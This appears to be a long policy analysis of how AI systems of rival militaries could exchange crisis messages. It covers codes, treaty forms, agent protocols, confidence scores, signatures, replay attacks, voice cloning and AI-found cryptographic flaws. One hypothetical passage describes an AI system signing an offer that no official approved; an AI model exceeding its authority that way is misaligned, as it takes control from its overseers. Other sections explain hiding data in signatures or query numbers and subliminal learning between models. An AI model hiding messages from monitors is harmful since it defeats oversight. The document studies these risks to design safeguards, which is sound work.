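| Meaning | What must be true before a sender may use a word | To the Americans "unarmed" means no missiles. To the Chinese it means no explosives of any kind. |
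| Action | What each side will do once the message arrives | The Americans expect the destroyer to move away. Its captain takes the notice as permission to sink the craft. |

Transport includes delivering the message within the receiving government. In 1995 Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry in advance that they would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry, for reasons that remain unknown. When Russia's early-warning system detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin put nuclear forces on high alert and spent several minutes considering whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases". Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, argue that the notice would have arrived if Norway had sent it to the Russian centre that handles such messages. They are probably right, since the centre is part of the defence ministry.

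The American and Russian centres test their link every two hours, with a person at each end. These tests are a good way to check that messages get through, but they can't show whether the two people would understand a launch notice the same way, or what their governments would do about it.

### Codes, forms and free text

Rival navies have used fixed codes for half a century. Two years after the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union adopted a table of short signals that ships could send by flag, lamp or radio. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) contains the table and the rules for using it. "UY3 – 2" means the sender is preparing a gunnery exercise and the danger lies to the east. "RU2 – 5" means a turn to port in about five minutes. The number after the dash can be a direction,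 a time, a course or a distance, depending on the signal before it.

A code this compact can be confused with other codes, so a ship first sends "YV1" to show that the following signals come from the US-Russian table. The receiver replies "ZL1" if it has understood and "ZL3" if it has not. The Navy tells crews not to use the similar replies in the international code. In that code, "ZL" without a number means that the signal was not understood, so a "ZL1" that lost its digit would take on the opposite meaning.

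Even this table is ambiguous at the vocabulary layer, because it gives distances in hundreds of "meters (yards)". If one captain sends "RT9 – 6" meaning 600 yards and another reads it as 600 metres, the second will expect about 50 metres more room than the first will leave. Two experienced crews would hardly notice the difference, but it might affect a program that steers by the number.

A code's larger weakness is that people can send only what its designers foresaw. The 2008 table has no signal for an unmanned craft that its owner can no longer control. The nearest entries are a notice about unattached survey equipment and a warning that the sender's own ship has a steering fault. The table also covers only one pair of navies. American allies have similar agreements with Russia, but the U.S. Navy warns that their tables may differ from its own.

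The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea reduces that second problem by giving navies a common set of signals and phrases. Twenty-one navies, including those of China and the United States, adopted it in 2014. However, it is voluntary and does not cover coast guards, which are involved in much of the confrontation in the South China Sea.

Forms can hold more information. The best-developed examples come from New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026. The U.S. Department of Defense publishes the treaty's numbered formats. Format 15, which announces a missile launch, has fields for the planned date, the launch area, the impact-area coordinates, and whether there will be more than one launch. Dates give the month in letters, so nobody can confuse 4 March with 3 April. The same identification code appears at the start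 of the message and in its last line, so a reader can tell if the end is missing. Each message also has a "remarks" field for anything the other fields don't cover.

If an entry is unclear, the receiving side has to send a query, and the other side has to answer it. This rule may be more useful than any of the form's fields, because it prepares both sides for the confusion that even a carefully negotiated form can cause.

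The forms also make messages faster to translate, process and approve. The American centre sends its notifications in English and leaves translation to the receiver, according to the U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*. Both sides have already agreed on the standard wording, so a computer can sometimes translate it. The U.S. Air Force wrote instructions for processing the forms of an earlier treaty automatically. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the notifications are in effect authorised in advance, so senior officials needn't approve each one. They doubt that Beijing would find this easy, because it isn't used to routine messages without constant supervision by senior officials.

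This is the closest that rivals have come to messages a machine could handle from end to end. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START. But the forms suit slow, scheduled events. Format 15 has a field for the day of a launch but not the hour, and a separate 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice. A warning system that detected a missile could check whether Russia had announced a launch from that area on that day, but the form wouldn't show whether the detected missile was the announced one.

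Some messages don't fit a standard form, so an official has to write them for the occasion. On September 11, 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the risk reduction centre to tell Moscow about the new alert level and added, "This is not directed at Russia". Like Johnson's message in 1967, it was useful because it explained the purpose of the action. Such messages are rare. In 2022 the American centre exchanged about 5,000 notifications with all its partners and classed only 12 as service or miscellaneous messages.

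An automated channel would probably need forms for measurements and free text for everything else. Difficulties arise when the text qualifies a measurement. If the American side completes every field correctly but adds under "remarks" that the position may be wrong, a program that reads only the fields will treat the position as reliable. One simple protection is to have a person read any message with a remark before the receiving system acts on it.

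Even a well-designed message format doesn't oblige either side to send messages. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, TIME reported, its daily updates stopped and only occasional launch notices still arrived. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) describes the 1988 launch agreement as a model of technical cooperation that can survive extreme political tension. It attributes the failure of the more ambitious joint data centre to disputes over missile defence and trust, which a better message format would not have settled.

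### What agent protocols settle

Software companies have been working on a similar problem for commercial AI. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects a model to outside tools and data. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it accepts. When a connection opens, the two programs agree on a protocol version. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, connects AI agents to each other. An agent publishes a card that lists its abilities and how to reach it. Other agents can give it tasks, and each task has a status such as "working", "failed" or "completed".

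These protocols cover transport and format well and include a little vocabulary. They leave nearly all of the meaning to the people or models that use them. Suppose a Chinese system asks an American one to move the stray craft away, and the task comes back "completed". That could mean that the American system sent the order, that the craft acknowledged it, or that the craft has actually left. All three are valid uses of A2A. (A signature can prove which system sent the word "completed", but not which of the three it meant.)

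This division of labour is sensible for companies, since a travel agency and a hospital need different definitions and can write their own. Two militaries could save a lot of engineering by building on the same protocols, but they would still have to agree on definitions, which is the hardest part.

### Readable on both sides and still incompatible

Two interpretable protocols can still be incompatible. Chinese and American officers may each find their own country's protocol perfectly clear even though the two don't match.

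Categories for AI incidents are likely to cause misunderstandings. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, in the sense of avoiding accidents, and security, in the sense of resisting attacks. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI *anquan* incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. If an American form has separate boxes for safety and security incidents, a translator has to choose one, and that choice affects whether the other side suspects an attacker. Karson and Koh note that the two governments have no shared definitions for such events. They recommend a common taxonomy and a standard notification template, and suggest starting from existing work such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents.

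Differences in thresholds are harder to spot because both sides can use exactly the same words. In the example at the start of this section, one side means ten seconds by "lost contact" and the other means ten minutes. If the Americans use the shorter threshold, the Chinese will receive many notices about craft that their own rules would count as healthy. Chinese officers may conclude that American craft are dangerously unreliable, or that the Americans are inventing faults as cover.

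Two systems that once read messages the same way can stop doing so if they run different software versions. The U.S. Navy's 2008 signal instruction replaced an earlier edition and changed so much that readers were told to review it in full. A ship's officer can ask which edition the other ship is using, but a program with last year's table will decode the message with that table, and the result will usually look reasonable.

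### What "0.9 confidence" is worth

Even a number can have a meaning that only one side knows. Suppose the American system tells the Chinese system that a small boat between the two fleets is a "fishing boat, 0.9 confidence". The Chinese system takes this to mean a 90% chance that the boat is harmless. American engineers know from years of records that the system is right only 60% of the time when it reports 0.9.

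To turn a probability into odds, one divides the chance of being right by the chance of being wrong:

- at face value, 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, or odds of 9 to 1
- according to the records, 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, or odds of 1.5 to 1

The receiver therefore uses odds six times too high. If its rules let a boat approach whenever the risk is under 15%, it will let this one through, because it calculates the risk as 10% when the true figure is 40%.

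The error grows with each additional report. Suppose the receiver starts with even odds and gets two independent reports of this kind. If it takes both at face value, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. Based on the records, the odds should be only 2.25 to 1, or about 69%.

Two sides can read the same confidence score differently even when the sender is honest and the link and message form work properly. Many AI systems produce a score between 0 and 1 that engineers call "confidence", although it doesn't match how often the system is right. A receiver can correct the score if it knows the system's record of accuracy, but a military may refuse to share that record because it would also show a rival which objects its sensors misidentify. Even if shared, the record may not hold in a crisis, because it comes mostly from peacetime, when most small boats really are fishing boats.

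### Messages that only machines can read

Language models can communicate without words by passing each other the lists of numbers they use internally to represent text. Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small extra network to convert one model's internal numbers into a form that a second model could use. In their tests, this was roughly twice as fast as exchanging text and a few percentage points more accurate. Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, let agents share their internal working memory and got answers about four times faster than with text.

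The gains come from long reasoning tasks among cooperating models. A notice about a stray craft has perhaps six fields, and a computer can already send and read it in a fraction of a second, so a faster encoding would save very little time.

The drawbacks would be much greater between rivals. An officer looking at such a message would see thousands of numbers with no agreed meaning. A translation into words could accompany it, but the officer could not independently check whether the translation was complete. The method in *Cache-to-Cache* also requires access to the insides of both models during training, which neither military is likely to give the other. And if either side retrained its model, the meaning of the numbers could shift without anyone changing the protocol.

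Human-readable symbols are not quite enough by themselves. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model that liked owls wrote lists of plain numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to like owls too, although a person reading them would have found nothing about birds. The effect appeared when the two models had the same starting point, and it depended on training, so receiving such a message wouldn't cause it. Still, it is a reason to limit what each field may contain and to keep a receiving system from learning from a rival's messages. The case for learned messages in a crisis channel looks weak, because short fixed forms give most of the speed and a person can check them.

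### Syria, February 2018

The US-Russian "deconfliction" line in Syria is the best-documented case of a working line that failed to prevent a fight. The two militaries used it from 2015 to keep their aircraft apart, and in 2017 they added a channel for ground forces. They had agreed on the Euphrates as a boundary, with small exceptions on both banks. The line often helped, as in September 2016, when the Russians used it to get the Americans to halt airstrikes that were hitting Syrian soldiers by mistake, according to the European Leadership Network's *The US-Russia Military Hotline in Europe*.

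On February 7, 2018, several hundred fighters attacked a position east of the river held by the Syrian Democratic Forces, a US-backed militia with American advisers present. The attackers included Syrian government forces and Russian contractors from the Wagner Group. In U.S. Central Command's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018), the American air commander said that the coalition had seen the force gathering for a week and had reminded the Russians who was at the position. When the attack began, American officers called the Russians again, and coalition officials approved strikes only after that call. The strikes lasted more than three hours, and the Pentagon estimated at the time that they killed about a hundred attackers.

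Weiss and Ng (2019), in *Collision Avoidance*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, report that the Russian officers on those calls dismissed the American warnings and denied any connection with the attackers. Further calls during the fighting had no effect either.

*Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025), a later paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), gives a different version, in which Russia warned the Americans to vacate the position, the Americans replied that they were staying, and Russia misread the reply and attacked. Steins cites Weiss and Ng, but in their account, as in Harrigian's, the Americans warned the Russians.

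The IST version resembles an earlier event. In the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022), the first head of the American ground cell recalls that in mid-2017 a Russian general gave American troops 48 hours to leave their base at al-Tanf. The American commander asked whether the Russians wanted to talk or fight, and they chose to talk. Steins seems to have combined the two episodes. Only the 2017 episode involved a demand to leave, and in that case the Russians understood the American answer and backed down.

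In February 2018 the calls went through, the interpreters translated them, and the Russians knew where the Americans were. But the Russian answer, which amounted to "not ours", was ambiguous. It could have meant that the Russian military didn't command these men, that it didn't know what they were doing, or that it knew and preferred to deny it. The line worked only if each side could speak for the forces around it, and nobody had settled whether those forces included contractors.

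The denial may have been a deception, however. Hamilton (2018), in *Russian and American De-Confliction Efforts in Syria*, judged that Russia probably approved the attack or at least knew about it beforehand. Weiss and Ng consider it possible that Wagner failed to coordinate with local Russian commanders, and conclude that the public evidence can't settle the matter. If Hamilton is right, better definitions would not have prevented the false denial.

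An automated version would have had the same weakness. A field labelled "forces under your control" would have come back "no", in the right format and within a second. A more useful field would cover the action layer by recording whether the state will treat a strike on these forces as a strike on itself. A state can answer falsely there too, but a false "no" gives up a public reason to retaliate. The Stanley Center also credits the American interpreters with catching meanings that went beyond the words in a call or letter, and two computers exchanging fields would not have had that help.

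### Finding the differences before a crisis

Shared test cases are the most direct way to find out whether two systems agree on meaning. Experts from both sides write a few hundred invented events, such as a craft that is silent for four minutes and then sends a garbled position. Each side runs the events through its own system, gives the other side the resulting messages, and reports what its system would do on receiving the other side's messages. Wherever the answers differ, a definition needs work. Because the events are invented, neither side has to reveal real operations, although a careful rival could still infer some thresholds from the answers. A government could also submit a less aggressive system than the one it deploys, so the method is good at finding honest misunderstandings but poor at detecting deception. Joint drills can add people and time pressure to the tests.

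Read-back helps with individual messages. Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instruction so that the controller can catch a mistake. The naval "ZL1" is a weaker check because it confirms only that the receiver believes it has understood. Between computers, copying the message back would show only that it had arrived intact, so the receiving system should return its interpretation, for example: "Your craft, no explosives aboard, will pass 600 metres astern of our ship. We will hold course." If the sender meant yards, or meant only that the craft had no missiles, its system can detect the mismatch. This takes one extra exchange, which lasts a fraction of a second between machines. The receiver also has to disclose part of its plan, which militaries will accept more readily for a course change than for a decision to fire.

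Version control keeps an agreement reliable over time. "YV1" identifies the naval code but not its edition, so an automated channel would need to put a version number in every message. Both sides would rerun the test cases before switching to a new version on an agreed date, and a system that received an unfamiliar version would pass the message to a person instead of guessing. The rule has to cover the AI models as well as the dictionary. If the American side retrains its classifier, "0.9 confidence" may come to mean 75% instead of 60%, and any correction the Chinese side worked out from the old records will be wrong, even though the definitions haven't changed.

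## Proving who sent a message

Shared definitions are of little use if a third party can forge the messages. On the telephone, people have usually identified callers by a familiar voice, the number on a display, or the word of the official who connected the call. All of these can fail, and one such failure nearly brought two nuclear-armed states to war.

### The 2008 hoax call

On November 28, 2008, two days after gunmen attacked Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. He threatened military action unless Pakistan acted at once against those behind the attack. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story, reported that the air force went to its highest alert and that fighters patrolled with live ammunition. A senior security official spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops towards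 India. The scare lasted nearly 24 hours. It began to ease after the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, telephoned the real Mukherjee and learned that he had not made the call.

Pakistan's procedure for such calls required staff to write down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry, involve the diplomatic mission, and then call back. According to Dawn's sources, staff did none of this because tension was so high. Dawn also reported that on December 6, the day the story appeared, the information minister, Sherry Rehman, insisted that officials had verified and cross-checked the call. If she was right, their checks failed to establish who was calling.

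Other governments' checks apparently worked. A year later, in Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war*, unnamed investigators said that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant using a smuggled phone in a Pakistani jail. He had first called Mukherjee's office posing as Zardari, and the operator told him that the minister would get back to him. American checks kept him from reaching Rice. (Pakistan's military spokesman did not believe a further claim, that Sheikh had got through to the army chief.)

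Before that, some senior diplomats and intelligence officials had been convinced that the hoaxer was someone in India's foreign ministry, because caller ID showed a Delhi number. India suggested that someone had manipulated the caller ID. The investigators concluded instead that the ministry had called to check on Sheikh's earlier call, which would mean that those officials mistook a security check for the hoax.

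Even asking the supposed sender's government about the 2008 hoax call to Zardari produced a wrong answer at first. American embassy cables described in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* record that an Indian official told American diplomats on December 1 that Mukherjee had telephoned Zardari. The official corrected this two days later. The ambassador suspected that someone had wrongly inferred the call from talking points that Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari called.

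The case is a good argument for a check that staff can't skip and that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Software can provide one, since a program can apply the same test to every message, even in a crisis.

### How a digital signature works

The usual way to prove who sent a message is a digital signature, which depends on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The sender keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to the other side. To sign a message, the sender's computer reduces it to a digest, a number that changes unpredictably if anyone alters even one letter. It then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature, which it sends with the message.

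Suppose the American system signs its messages with RSA, a signature scheme from 1977. Its public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, its private key is 7, and the digest of its message is 5.

- To sign, the American system calculates 5⁷ = 78,125 and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature.
- To check, the Chinese system calculates 14³ = 2,744 and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the digest that it works out for itself from the message.

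If someone changed the message on the way, its digest might be 6. The signature would still give 5, so the Chinese system would reject the message. To forge a new signature, an attacker would need the private key. The key is easy to find here, because 33 is 3 × 11 and the private key can be calculated from those two factors. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that multiplying two large primes is easy but finding them from the product is very hard. RSA's security depends on that difference.

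### A genuine message, sent twice

A signature proves who signed a message, but not when it was sent. Suppose a Chinese radar shows something odd at 14:00. The Chinese system asks the American one about it and gets the signed answer "no launch detected". A third party records the exchange. At 15:00 the radar shows something odd again. The Chinese system asks again, but the third party blocks the American answer and sends the recorded one instead.

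| Field | Recorded at 14:00 | What the Chinese system finds at 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and recipient | United States to China | Correct |
| Text | "No launch detected" | Correct form |
| Time of signing | 14:00:02 | An hour old, when the limit is 30 seconds |
| Query number | 7314 | Wrong, because the new query was number 9052 |
| Signature | Valid | Still valid |

The receiver can recognize a replayed recording of an old message by its time of signing. The attacker can't update that time, because changing any signed field would make the signature fail. But this works only if the receiver's clock is right. Many systems set their clocks by satellite signals, which an attacker can imitate. If a Chinese receiver's clock ran an hour slow, a recording made an hour earlier would look new.

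The query number is a one-time number that the Chinese system generates for each query and that the American system has to include in its answer. A recording made at 14:00 can't contain a number generated at 15:00, and the check doesn't depend on either system's clock. The recipient field guards against a related trick, in which an attacker forwards a genuine message to a state it wasn't meant for.

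The receiver can't match an unprompted warning to a query, so the sender numbers these warnings in order. If number 212 arrives twice, the second copy is a replay. If 214 follows 212, a message is missing. But if an attacker intercepts 213 and delivers it an hour late, its number will still be the one the receiver expects, and only the time of signing will look wrong. The receiver can guard against this by replying to every unprompted warning with a query.

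### Exchanging keys without trust

These checks all depend on the Chinese system holding the real American public key. If an impostor can get it to accept a different key, the impostor's forgeries will pass.

The 1963 hotline is a precedent for rivals exchanging keys. Its machines encrypted messages with one-time tapes, long strips of random characters that served as the keys. The sending machine combined each character of the message with the next one on the tape, and the receiving machine used an identical tape to reverse the process. Operators never used a stretch of tape twice. Under the agreement, each government prepared the tapes for its own messages, and its embassy in the other capital delivered them. Neither side had to reveal its secret ciphers or rely on the other to protect what it sent.

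The tapes kept messages secret but were less effective at authenticating them. An eavesdropper who correctly guessed the text of a message could have altered chosen characters without the tape, and the receiving machine would have decrypted the altered version as usual. The delivery of the tapes by embassy is therefore the part worth copying.

Public keys are easier to deliver because nobody has to keep them secret. Each side would generate a pair of keys on its own equipment, and the private key would never leave that equipment. A diplomat would carry the public key to the other capital, where officials would compare its digest with one read out over the hotline. The receiving side would then choose a random number and ask the sender to sign it. A valid signature would show that the sender holds the matching private key. An impostor would have to compromise both the embassy delivery and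 the hotline call. Neither government needs to trust the other's intentions, because the exchange establishes only which key the other side uses.

A dishonest government might still choose its key maliciously. HAWK is a proposed signature scheme whose designers said it had a set of protections against this. Dao (2026) refuted that claim in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, and noted that the scheme's software barely checked whether a public key was well formed. One protection of this kind ensures that a single signature can't fit two different messages. Without it, a state could send a threat and later maintain that it had signed something harmless. A receiving state should therefore test a rival's key before accepting it.

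### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone, or something, used the private key, but not that a signed reading is true or that the government meant to send it. *To the Point of Failure* (Walker and Wehsener, 2022) lists ways in which crisis links break down, including cyber attacks, insiders, factions within a government that want to block negotiations, and staff who send the wrong message by mistake. Any of these could produce a message with a valid signature.

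An attacker who controls a terminal can have it sign false messages without stealing the key, because an automated channel has to be ready to sign at any hour. Keeping the key in a separate tamper-resistant device stops the attacker from copying it, but not from using it while they control the terminal.

Insiders are easier to guard against, at least for messages that can wait a minute. The two governments could agree that a serious message needs signatures from two officers with separate keys. Each officer would also need a separate device that displays the message being signed, because a hacked terminal could show both of them "no launch detected" while submitting a threat for signing.

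The hardest case is an AI system that sends a message no official intended, because nobody has stolen or broken anything. For example, the American system might offer, without any official's approval, to shut down the stray craft if the Chinese destroyer holds its fire. The signature, time and query number would all be correct, so the Chinese government would have good reason to treat the offer as a promise, and to see bad faith when the Americans didn't keep it.

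Separate keys for machines and officers can reduce this danger. The American system could sign measurements with a machine key, but any offer, threat or statement of purpose would need an officer's key. The Chinese system would reject an offer signed only with the machine key. Separate keys don't help if officers approve whatever the system drafts, but they do show the rival whether a person was involved, which an ordinary signature does not.

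Both sides also need a way to cancel a stolen key. A false cancellation from a thief would do limited harm because it would only push the two sides onto a backup link. A forged message introducing a new key would be much more dangerous, so the receiving side should accept a new key only after confirming it through the embassy.

Key cancellation also gives a government an excuse after a threat goes badly, because it can say that somebody stole its key. The rival can use the signature to prove which key signed the threat, but not who used the key.

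### Cloned voices and biometric checks

If officials fall back on the telephone, impersonation becomes a danger again. *Playing Telephone*, a report for IST (Walker 2022), lists about twenty successful hoax calls to leaders and senior officials between 2003 and 2022. Two Russian pranksters known as Vovan and Lexus made most of them. In March 2022 they reached the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, after someone posing as an aide at the Ukrainian embassy emailed a request to a government department, which forwarded it to the defence ministry. The callers needed little technology because officials passed them along without checking who they were.

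AI has made voices easier to fake. In mid-June 2025 someone set up an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov" and used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The likely aim was to gain access to information or accounts, according to a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*.

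An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts to impersonate Marco Rubio had failed and were "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*). The State Department still warned every embassy and consulate. Futurism quotes Hany Farid, an expert on faked media, as saying that 15 to 20 seconds of recorded speech is enough to clone a voice. Any leader who gives speeches has been recorded for far longer than that.

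Later impostors have done better. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) reports that a fake prime minister of Singapore joined a Zoom call and helped to take US$3.8 million from one victim. In October 2026 Mexican authorities arrested a former state treasurer on suspicion of using cloned voices to extort money from judges, governors and presidential staff, according to *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (Jamaica Observer, 2026). Both cases were about money, and none of the targets was deciding whether to put an air force on alert, but they show that a familiar face or voice is now poor evidence of who is calling.

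IST's answer is biometric verification, meaning checks of a person's physical features. Under the proposal by Steins, each device on a crisis link would scan the sender's fingerprint, eye, face or voice before transmitting anything. The sender could also choose from preset codes such as "No launch detected", which would leave less room for ambiguity. Steins rates the methods as follows:

| Method | Security | Ease of use between states | Risk of misuse |
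|---|---|---|---|
| Voiceprint | Medium | High | High |
| Fingerprint | Medium to high | High | Medium to low |
| Face | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Iris or retina | High | Medium | Low |

A voiceprint is easy to adopt but also easy to abuse through voice cloning. Walker recommended voice recognition software in 2022 but warned in the same report that machines were getting better at imitating voices. By 2026, a voice check on its own would be hard to justify.

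Fingerprints and eye scans are harder to imitate, but an officer can't change them if the data is stolen, whereas a government can replace a stolen key within a day. The scan also happens on the sender's device. Unless the sender hands over its leaders' biometric records, which would be valuable to a rival intelligence service, the receiver learns only that the device reported a match, and a hacked device can report one falsely. A preset code needs a time and a query number like any other message, because "No launch detected" is the message an attacker would most want to replay.

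Biometric checks would be most useful for controlling access to an officer's signing device, so that no one else could use it if it were stolen. They add nothing to messages that machines send by themselves.

### When the cryptography itself fails

A signature scheme is only as strong as the mathematical problem behind it, and AI is now finding flaws in such schemes. HAWK, the scheme that Dao examined, was a candidate for an American standard for signatures that resist quantum computers, which could one day break most signatures in use today. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) then reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack. One researcher, who was not a specialist in this branch of cryptography, guided the work, which took about 60 hours and cost roughly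 $100,000.

The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. For the smallest version of the scheme, this cut the expected work of recovering a private key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would have restored their strength, but HAWK's appeal was that it was small and fast. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. HAWK's candidacy ended the next day, according to the slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, the official list from the American standards agency NIST, confirms that the designers withdrew it.

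Nobody was relying on HAWK, so the attack did no direct harm, but it should worry the builders of a crisis channel because it was so ordinary. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack combined tools specialists already knew and required no fundamentally new mathematics. He also argued that public-key schemes depend on a handful of problems that too few people have studied for anyone to be sure they are hard. A rival with a strong model could find a similar flaw and keep it secret.

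Researchers have since found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, too. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agents, working with cryptographers, made it cheaper to forge signatures with old 1024-bit RSA keys, though larger keys remain secure. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer quantum-resistant standards were unaffected, but they did not name the algorithms (KBY Technologies, *OpenAI and Anthropic Cryptography Statement*, 2026). The US National Security Agency had already told operators of national security systems to move to the newer standards faster, according to the newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws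 but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

A channel that two states negotiate over years and then run for decades therefore can't depend on one algorithm. Each message should identify the scheme that signed it, and both systems should be able to switch schemes without rebuilding the channel. The replacement should depend on a different mathematical problem. Otherwise one discovery could break both schemes, which would be a common-cause failure. NIST follows this reasoning in its own choices, which *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) describes as "cryptographic insurance". Its standards already include one signature scheme that uses lattices, a kind of geometric grid, and another that uses only digest functions (NIST, 2026).

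Two rivals could put two signatures on every message. The United States would choose one signature scheme and China the other, and a message would count only if both signatures were valid. An attacker would have to break both schemes to forge a message, and neither government would have to trust the other's choice. Two signatures take up more space than one, but this hardly matters for a notice with six fields.

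If the two systems agree on an authentication scheme each time they connect, an attacker may be able to steer them towards an old one with a known flaw. The governments should retire each scheme on a fixed date, after which both systems refuse it. They also need to install the replacement and exchange its keys in peacetime. If they wait until someone publishes an attack on the old scheme, the courier carrying the new keys may not reach the embassy until the crisis is over.

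## Checking that the reported data are true

A digital signature can't show whether a rival's data are true. Arms-control engineers faced this problem decades before anyone proposed linking AI systems. They expected to need monitoring stations inside the states that might cheat in order to enforce a ban on nuclear tests.

### A monitoring station on a rival's soil

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked on this problem for years. Suppose the United States places a seismometer, which records vibrations in the ground, inside the Soviet Union to detect underground nuclear tests. The Americans worry that the Soviets will replace the readings of a real test with those of a quiet day, so they need messages that the Soviets can't forge. The Soviets want to read every message before it leaves the country, because they worry that the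 station will also send other information.

Simmons (1985) explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* why a code with a single secret key can't satisfy both sides. If the hosts have the key, they can read the messages but also forge them. If they get each key only after its message has gone out, they may discover smuggled information too late. Simmons instead used two linked keys, as digital signatures do. The station keeps the key that encrypts its messages, and the hosts receive the key that decrypts them. The hosts can then read each message and compare it with what they expect before passing it on, but they can't forge one that the Americans would accept.

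A real station needed further protection. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a design in which engineers put the seismometers in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete. The seismometers would record the vibrations from any attempt to dig them out. The station also had to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it. Otherwise a government could disown an embarrassing reading by claiming that the official who made the key had defected and forged the reading.

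Each side would suspect hidden functions in equipment the other had built. One remedy was for the builder to supply several identical devices and let the other side take some apart. If the builder rigs one of ten devices and the inspectors dismantle nine at random, they have a one-in-ten chance of missing the rigged one.

By 1988 Simmons considered the technical problem solved. The scheme in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* chains together two or more authentication systems, so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. A forged reading will be detected unless all the parties conspire. But Simmons assumed from the start that a deceiver would forge, alter or resend the data, so the scheme offers no protection if someone causes the instrument itself to take a false reading.

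The test-ban stations that now report to Vienna have some defence against that too. According to Sandia National Laboratories' slides *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), the equipment sits in a locked vault with a switch that detects intruders. Analysts also watch each station's background noise for sudden changes and compare its signals with those of other stations. This comparison is hard to defeat because the waves from a real explosion reach each station at a different time. If they travel at about 8 kilometres per second, a station 800 kilometres further away should record them 100 seconds later. To fake an explosion, a state would have to produce false signals at many stations at the right times, including some in other countries.

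### Hidden messages inside valid ones

While working on a related problem, Simmons discovered that an authenticated message can secretly carry extra information. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. Trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a surprise attack would have to destroy all 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report either "missile" or "no missile", sign the report and send it to Moscow through an American facility.

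Simmons realised that the signature could reveal the location. In the simplest version, the Soviet designers choose a scheme in which every message has two valid encrypted forms. The Americans can decrypt either form and get exactly the message they agreed to, but Moscow can read the sensor's choice of form as a 0 or a 1. With 1,024 forms, a message could carry ten hidden bits, enough to number every silo. Moscow could then aim at 100 silos instead of 1,000, so a system meant to reassure both sides would have made a first strike easier.

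Some widely used signature schemes let a device hide information in its signatures because they mix a new random number into each one. The device can try random numbers until one produces a signature containing the ten bits to be sent, which takes about a thousand attempts on average. By 1998, Simmons wrote, the most popular schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits. Anderson's remedy is to use a scheme that always produces the same signature for the same message, such as RSA.

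The United States never used the missile plan. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), Simmons attributed this to its cost, and the National Security Agency thought the leak would have been easy to prevent. A reader of the blog suspected that Simmons had confused the Minuteman with the newer MX missile, but the mathematics doesn't depend on which missile it was.

In an automated crisis channel, the more likely danger is a leak from one's own side. A compromised program in the American system could send secrets to China by hiding them in the random part of a signature, or in the random query numbers that guard against replayed messages. American officers reading the traffic would see nothing wrong. Any field that a program can fill freely could hide secrets, which is another reason to prefer short, fixed forms.

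### Where the falsehood enters

False data can enter at four points between an event and the officer or system that acts on it. The table reuses the example of the stray American craft.

| Where it enters | Example | What a signature does | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | The US Navy disguises another boat as the stray craft, and Chinese cameras follow the wrong one. | Nothing. The cameras accurately record a staged scene. | A different type of sensor, or a longer look |
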